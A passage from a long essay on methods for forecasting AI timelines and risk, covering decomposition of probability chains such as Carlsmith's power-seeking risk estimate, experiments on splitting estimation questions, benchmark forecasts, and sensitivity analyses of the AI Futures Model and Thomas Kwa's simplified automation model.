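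Carlsmith anticipated this objection, and he accepts that people may not update enough on earlier premises and that the number of premises can affect the answer. But he points out that some events do require many conditions, which a forecast with few premises can hide. He also rewrote the argument as three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones, and he doesn't claim much for it.

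Others object to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to break into steps. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, considers Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate much too low. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland argues that asking how catastrophe could happen, instead of how humanity could reach a state where it is very unlikely, may bias estimates downward. Suppose safety requires four achievements and a forecaster gives each a 70 percent chance. The chance of all four is 24 percent, so moderate numbers for each step imply a 76 percent chance of failing to reach safety.

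The bias can also be upward when a forecaster lists alternative routes to an event, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If the forecaster gives each of ten independent routes a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65 percent. If the true chance of each is 2 percent, the combined chance should be 18 percent.

The multiplication is correct in all these cases, so the dispute is about whether people can supply the right conditional probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds almost no tests of this for yes-or-no events and suggests that four forecasters could run a small one in less than six hours. Until someone does, a forecaster can at least estimate the overall probability directly before estimating the separate steps. If her direct estimate differs widely from the product of the steps, she has to find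 out which of her beliefs is wrong.

### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists have tested the method more thoroughly on quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions with known answers. About half answered directly, and the others estimated parts, which the researchers then combined. For example, to work out how much Polaroid colour film Americans used in a year, these students estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the film used per owner, and the share that was colour.

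The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. Splitting the question did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It made little difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students already knew fairly well, and helped most on questions they knew little about. In one group, the median error for pounds of tobacco produced fell from a factor of 103 to 2.1.

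The benefit of splitting a question into steps depended on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten questions. The table gives the average errors (geometric means).

| Quantity | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
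| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
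| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting the question into steps improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers could have been due to chance. It made three of the four estimates of smaller numbers worse. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted the gain for large numbers, because people find it hard to judge numbers in the millions and tend to guess too low.

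Splitting a question helps only if people know the parts better than the whole and their errors don't reinforce one another, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The wheat question met these conditions. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Its calculation also started from the US population, which the median guess got wrong by a factor of nearly 2. Under the formula for combined errors, splitting a question into six parts with independent errors helps only if the typical error in each part, measured in logarithms, is less than 41 percent of the error in a direct estimate. If the errors move together, the limit is 17 percent.

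The researchers therefore recommend splitting a question only when a pretest suggests that the answer is both very uncertain and very large, and that people disagree less about the parts and the recombined answer than about a direct estimate. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

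Splitting questions did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who answered directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 11 percent were. Those who answered split questions expected 33 percent to be that close, but only 9 percent were. Connolly and Dean (1997) found similar overconfidence when programming students estimated how long software projects and their subtasks would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in ranges that the students had given about a 1 percent chance.

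These experiments support splitting up the estimate of an enormous, unfamiliar quantity, such as the compute needed for full automation. They offer less support for a chain like Carlsmith's, whose factors are probabilities. Judging how governments would respond to a trillion-dollar AI failure may be no easier than judging the whole risk.

### A test on AI benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues tested a version of the method that estimates the steps from data. They compared six ways to forecast the benchmark scores of the best AI systems. Two use an S-shaped curve to predict the score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then convert this into a score with an S-shaped curve.

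They tried two capability measures. One, PC-1, is the main component in a principal-components analysis of benchmark scores, like Burnham's. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two systems' answers and vote for the better one. (The Epoch Capabilities Index could fill the same role.)

The backtest split 38 systems into four groups by release date. It fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the leading systems across six benchmarks.

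| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting an intermediate measure first improved the final forecast in three of four cases but made it much worse in the fourth, so the extra step doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The test was also small, because few systems lead the field at any time and some test periods lasted only two months.

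Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecast. This was only the second-best method, but nearly every leading system had an Elo rating. In February 2025 they predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench (where 1 is the level of human experts) and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

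| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench | 66 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two forecasts assume that developers give each system the best available software and tools. For systems with a simple setup, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54 and 55 percent. They made only a simple-setup forecast for RE-Bench, which partly explains why that forecast was so low. The RE-Bench result also covers only five of the seven tasks. Still, they expected AI to match the experts around December 2026, and it did so about a year earlier. Their 95 percent interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date.

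On the first two benchmarks, the method was about as accurate as the survey. On RE-Bench, the survey was much closer. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because almost all the systems they used to fit them predated the shift to reasoning. With two steps, an analyst can at least look for the source of such an error by checking whether Elo ratings rose faster than the straight-line forecast or whether systems with a given rating became better at these tasks. A direct forecast from the release date doesn't allow that check.

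### Choosing between the methods, and combining them

Forecasting in separate steps works best when each step has its own evidence and the errors have different causes. Acemoglu's calculation meets the first condition but probably not the second. A single model is better when one cause affects several steps, or when a later step changes an earlier one, as when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But the model must represent these connections correctly, and GATE's investment forecast shows how inaccurate a connected model can be.

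When both methods are available, their disagreement can be more useful than their average. The average of Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's would describe an economy that matches neither forecast. No plausible change to Acemoglu's inputs closes the gap, so it is better to look for evidence on which tasks AI can take over and how much it speeds up research.

A forecaster can also use a single model for some steps and judgement for the rest. Carlsmith invites readers to use their own probability for his first premise, which could come from a simulation. Changing only that probability, from 65 to 95 percent, raises his total from 5.1 to 7.5 percent. But if powerful AI arrives much sooner in the simulation, there is also less time to make it safe, so the later probabilities should change too.

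It is therefore better to take whole scenarios from the simulation than a single probability. Suppose AI progress is fast in 40 percent of simulations and slow in the rest. The forecaster judges that dangerous systems are deployed in 60 percent of the fast futures and 30 percent of the slow ones, and that people then fail to regain control in 50 and 10 percent of those cases, respectively. The risk is 30 percent in a fast future and 3 percent in a slow one, or 13.8 percent overall. Averaging each step across the scenarios before multiplying gives only 10.9 percent, because it ignores that both steps are more likely when progress is fast.

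This arrangement also makes forecasts easier to revise. If new measurements raise the share of fast simulations from 40 to 80 percent, the overall risk rises to 24.6 percent, and the forecaster doesn't have to change her judgements. With a plain chain of probabilities, she would have to remember that the news affects every step.

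## What does varying the assumptions reveal?

The forecaster at the end of the last section did a small sensitivity analysis when she raised the share of fast simulations from 40 to 80 percent and recalculated the risk. A single best-fit run doesn't show which input the answer depends on most, or how wrong that input would have to be before someone should change a plan. To find out, a modeller can change one parameter at a time, measure how much of the spread in the results each parameter causes, or search many scenarios for the conditions in which a particular plan fails.

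### Changing one parameter at a time

The three-parameter uplift model is simple enough to rework by hand. In the model, the time until Automated Coder (AC) is d · log₂((u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1)), where d is the doubling time, u₀ is today's uplift and u_AC is the uplift that AC requires. Kokotajlo's medians give 21 months. The table varies one parameter at a time and keeps the other two at his medians.

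| Parameter | Base value | Values tried | Months until AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 and 7 months | 15 and 30 |
| Uplift today | 2 | 4 and 1.2 | 13 and 33 |
| Uplift required for AC | 20 | 10 and 40 | 16 and 26 |

Today's uplift makes the largest difference, about 20 months, and is the only one of the three that someone could measure directly now. Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if good studies of uplift came out every six months.

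The ranking depends on the ranges, and some ranges are better supported than others. The uplifts of 1.2 and 4 come from a METR study and an Anthropic staff survey, but 10 and 40 are half and double the base value. According to GAO's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, US government guidance on cost estimates, varying a factor by a subjective percentage is not a valid test, and analysts should document where each range comes from. If a careful study narrowed today's uplift to between 1.7 and 2.3, varying it would move AC by less than five months, and it would drop from first place to last.

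### When parameters act together

Lengthening the doubling time to 7 months adds 8.5 months to the base forecast, and lowering today's uplift to 1.2 adds 11.6. If these effects were additive, making both changes would give a forecast of 41 months. The formula gives 46, because a longer doubling time adds more time when more doublings remain. Changing one parameter at a time would not reveal this interaction.

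Variance-based analysis captures it. The modeller lets all the parameters vary at once and divides the variance of the results among them. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of a parameter X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the model's output. To calculate it, the modeller fixes X at one value, averages the output over all the other parameters, repeats this for every value of X, and finds the variance of those averages. The total-order index adds every interaction that involves X.

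Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5 or 7 months, today's uplift is equally likely to be 4 or 1.2, and neither depends on the other. The table gives the months until AC.

| | Uplift today of 4 | Uplift today of 1.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 9.3 | 23.0 | 16.2 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 18.6 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 34.5 | 24.2 |

The four results have a variance of 182. The two averages for the doubling time have a variance of 65, so the doubling time's first-order index is 36 percent. The index for today's uplift is 58 percent. The remaining 6 percent comes from the interaction between the two parameters, and adding it to each first-order index gives total-order indices of 42 and 64 percent. A first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the parameter's exact value. A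 parameter with a total-order index near zero can safely stay fixed.

Models with more parameters need more runs. A standard sampling scheme takes N × (k + 2) runs for N samples and k parameters, so 1,000 samples and 33 parameters require 35,000 runs. One run of the AI Futures Model takes about a second on its server, so the whole analysis would take about ten hours.

Correlated parameters are harder to handle because the standard indices assume independence. The doubling time of 3.5 months and the uplift of 4 both come from Anthropic's staff surveys, so anyone who trusts the surveys will accept both. If the values that make AC arrive early always occurred together, only the results of 9.3 and 46.0 months would remain. The variance would rise from 182 to 336, and nobody could tell how much of it each parameter caused.

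### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, developed it for problems such as water supply, where experts can't agree on probabilities. The analyst tests each plan against a wide range of scenarios, marks the ones in which it fails, and looks for a simple description of what those scenarios have in common.

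Suppose a government needs 18 months to set up an inspection body for AI companies, and the plan fails if AC arrives first. A more expensive plan takes 12 months. With the required uplift fixed at 20, the uplift formula gives the conditions under which each plan fails.

| Doubling time | 18-month plan fails if today's uplift is above | 12-month plan fails if today's uplift is above |
|---|---|---|
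| 3.5 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 months | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 7 months | 4.2 | 6.8 |

The search shows that the slower plan fails over much of the plausible range, although it is adequate under the best-fit forecast of 21 months, with three months to spare. If today's uplift is at most 4 and the doubling time is at least 3.5 months, the faster plan can fail only when uplift is above 2.8 and the doubling time is below 4.5 months. The government therefore needs to judge whether the cases where the faster plan works and the slower one fails are likely enough to justify the extra cost. It doesn't need a full probability distribution for AC to do this.

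The AI Futures Model could support a search like this. Since August 2026 it has simulated the leading system's training run, and the AI Futures Project says this lets the model predict the effect of policies that cut the compute available for AI development. An analyst could test such a policy across thousands of parameter settings and look for those in which it delays AI development too little.

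### What drives the AI Futures Model

The model's developers published a basic sensitivity analysis with the December 2025 version. The date of AC depended most on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, then on the current doubling time and the time horizon that AC requires. According to METR, changing only the assumption about whether doublings get easier could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

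A different parameter, the rate at which AI's research taste improves with effective compute, matters most for the period between AC and superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Several other parameters could also stretch this period beyond six and a half years, including how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research, how much unlimited coding labour could speed it up, and how good the AI's taste already is when it reaches AC.

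Changing one parameter shows its total effect but not how that effect arises. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noticed that switching from doublings that each take 10 percent less time to doublings of equal length stretched the period after AC from 2.7 years to over 4. The developers had described time horizons as mattering only before AC. One of them suspected that the period grew because AC arrived later, when the model assumes slower growth in compute. He delayed AC to about January 2040 in two ways, by making doublings speed up less and by raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months. In both cases, superintelligence followed four years and two months later. He concluded that the parameter acts mostly by changing when AC arrives, though it may also have a smaller direct effect.

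Kokotajlo raised another problem with these tests. Switching to exponential growth with everything else fixed moved his AC date by five years, but he wasn't sure everything else should stay fixed. Someone who expects exponential growth interprets a time horizon differently, so they might choose a different requirement for AC. A test that changes only the growth assumption may describe a combination of beliefs nobody holds.

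The effect of an assumption also depends on the rest of the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the same switch to exponential growth in the *AI 2027* model delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by only 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028. The *AI 2027* model assumed a much larger speedup from AI before that milestone, which probably made the shape of the trend matter less.

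### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, built a model with eight to see whether the conclusions survived simplification. It took him about 15 hours. METR published the equations, which in slightly different notation are

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · ln(C·S / E_half))

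S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and σ is the sigmoid used in the Epoch index. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how much harder further improvements become. The parameter v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

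In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour, where f is the share of tasks AI does. When AI does 90 percent of tasks, effective labour is ten times as high. The AI Futures Model gave a factor of 32 for coding labour at the same level of automation, because it allows slight substitution between tasks, which Kwa rules out. He also assumes that automation approaches 100 percent without reaching it and that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. He chose all three assumptions to be conservative. His formula for combining labour and compute is less conservative because it sets no limit on what more labour can achieve.

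The median simulation passes 99 percent automation in mid- to late 2032. Kwa then fixed each parameter in turn at a series of values, drew the others at random, and recorded the median date, which is much the same calculation as for a first-order Sobol index. The parameters β and v mattered most.

Going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of the range for v and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. Kwa starts the model with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, the 1,000-fold increase takes 2.7 years and the 240-million-fold increase takes 7.5. The division of research between labour and compute hardly affects the date, because both inputs grow quickly.

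Kwa found that a β of 0.9, near the top of his range, still gave a median of 2034, and that v had to be close to the slow end of its range to push the median into 2036. Dates well after 2036 would need both a high β and a slow v. He therefore expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that Kwa's model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. Another commenter changed the equations so that a shortage of compute could hold back research however much labour there was. Economists often regard whether such a bottleneck exists as crucial, but adding it delayed automation by only about two years. When the commenter then set β so high that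 software never improved, growth in compute alone still brought automation to 99 percent by 2045.

That second test raises a serious objection, because it shows how much of the result comes from the assumed growth in compute and the assumed automation curve. Varying v changes the curve's steepness, but every version approaches 100 percent. A curve that levelled off at 90 percent would never reach 99, whatever values the eight parameters took. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape was very important and asked for ideas for measuring it.

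### Three anchors, similar dates

The uplift and revenue anchors that the AI Futures Project added in August 2026 also changed the structure, and they gave dates for AC similar to those from time horizons. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast as a result. Lifland and colleagues report that he thought a fourth method agreed. It assumes that real progress runs at 60 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which puts AC in early 2028.

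Besides the forecasters' possible bias, another reason to discount this agreement is that the anchors share a model. An anchor sets only how much capability AC requires. The rest of the model, including its projections of compute and staff, determines when a company gets there. Suppose the three anchors require 28, 30 and 33 more points on the Epoch index (these figures are invented). AC is then 22, 24 and 26 months away if capability grows by 15 points a year, and 17, 18 and 20 months away if it grows by 20. The anchors agree about equally well in both cases, so their agreement is not evidence about the rate of growth.

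Halstead identified a weakness in this shared part. The projections of compute and staff were rough, the developers had not updated them since December 2025, and he had since come to expect more investment. By the earlier formula for correlated forecasts, three forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.7 are worth only 1.25 independent ones. The agreement gave no protection against the surprise of November 2026.

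### Several models of one company's code

Kwa's second test, from July 2026, uses published numbers to show the same problem. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa asked how much more productive that made a researcher, assuming that AI helped only with coding and that researchers had previously spent half their time coding.

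The Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa compared this with the more general constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, varying how easily code can replace other research work.

| Ease of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50 percent | 2.83 |
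| 2 | 4.8 | 83 percent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 percent | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because the time spent coding and the size of the coding speedup offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding far faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough.

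Kwa shows that this cancellation is a coincidence, because it is exact when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. His approximation implies that raising the substitution parameter from 1 to 1.1 changes the uplift by 0.2 percent when output has risen eightfold, but by about 6 percent when it has risen thirtyfold. The result could therefore become much more sensitive to the choice of function as AI writes more code.

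He also tried a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which gave an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. All the models he considered plausible therefore gave an uplift above 2. But they share two inputs, the eightfold increase and the 50 percent share of time spent coding, and changing either has a larger effect than changing the model. With the Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift would be 1.87 if researchers had spent 30 percent of their time coding and 4.29 if they had spent 70 percent. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

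The eightfold increase is doubtful too. In an earlier METR trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by the central estimate of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought that once low-value code was excluded as well, the true increase might be nearer 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of 1.58 under Cobb-Douglas. He also objected to inferring so much from a single measure.

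The estimate could also be too low. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5, which is a reasonable guess, but it depends on his view that the added code is mostly useful. The agreement between his production functions doesn't support that view.

### Who chooses the ranges?

The AI Futures Project's own forecasters show how much depends on the ranges. They share one set of equations, but each chooses parameters and then adjusts the output. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for AC in August 2026:

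| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates differ by five months and the late ones by 40 years. Even if each forecaster ran a flawless sensitivity analysis on his own ranges, the results wouldn't show whose ranges were right. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged even as the predicted dates approached. One of the developers replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

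Publishing results for more than one set of ranges can show readers how much a forecast depends on the ranges chosen. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's takeoff model, presents 10,000 runs with the standard distributions alongside a second set that uses a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks. Readers still have to decide which of the two compute distributions to believe.

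Narrowing the range of forecast dates requires evidence. In the discussion of his February model, Kwa argued that even rough estimates of uplift already made some of the latest dates unlikely. If AI did at most 20 percent of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, he reasoned, automation was rising too steeply for AC to take until 2049, and he expected AC before about 2045. The developer he was answering thought there was too little evidence about uplift, or the shape of its trend, to support this argument. Both agreed that uplift could plausibly become a better guide than time horizons by the end of 2026, once there was more data.
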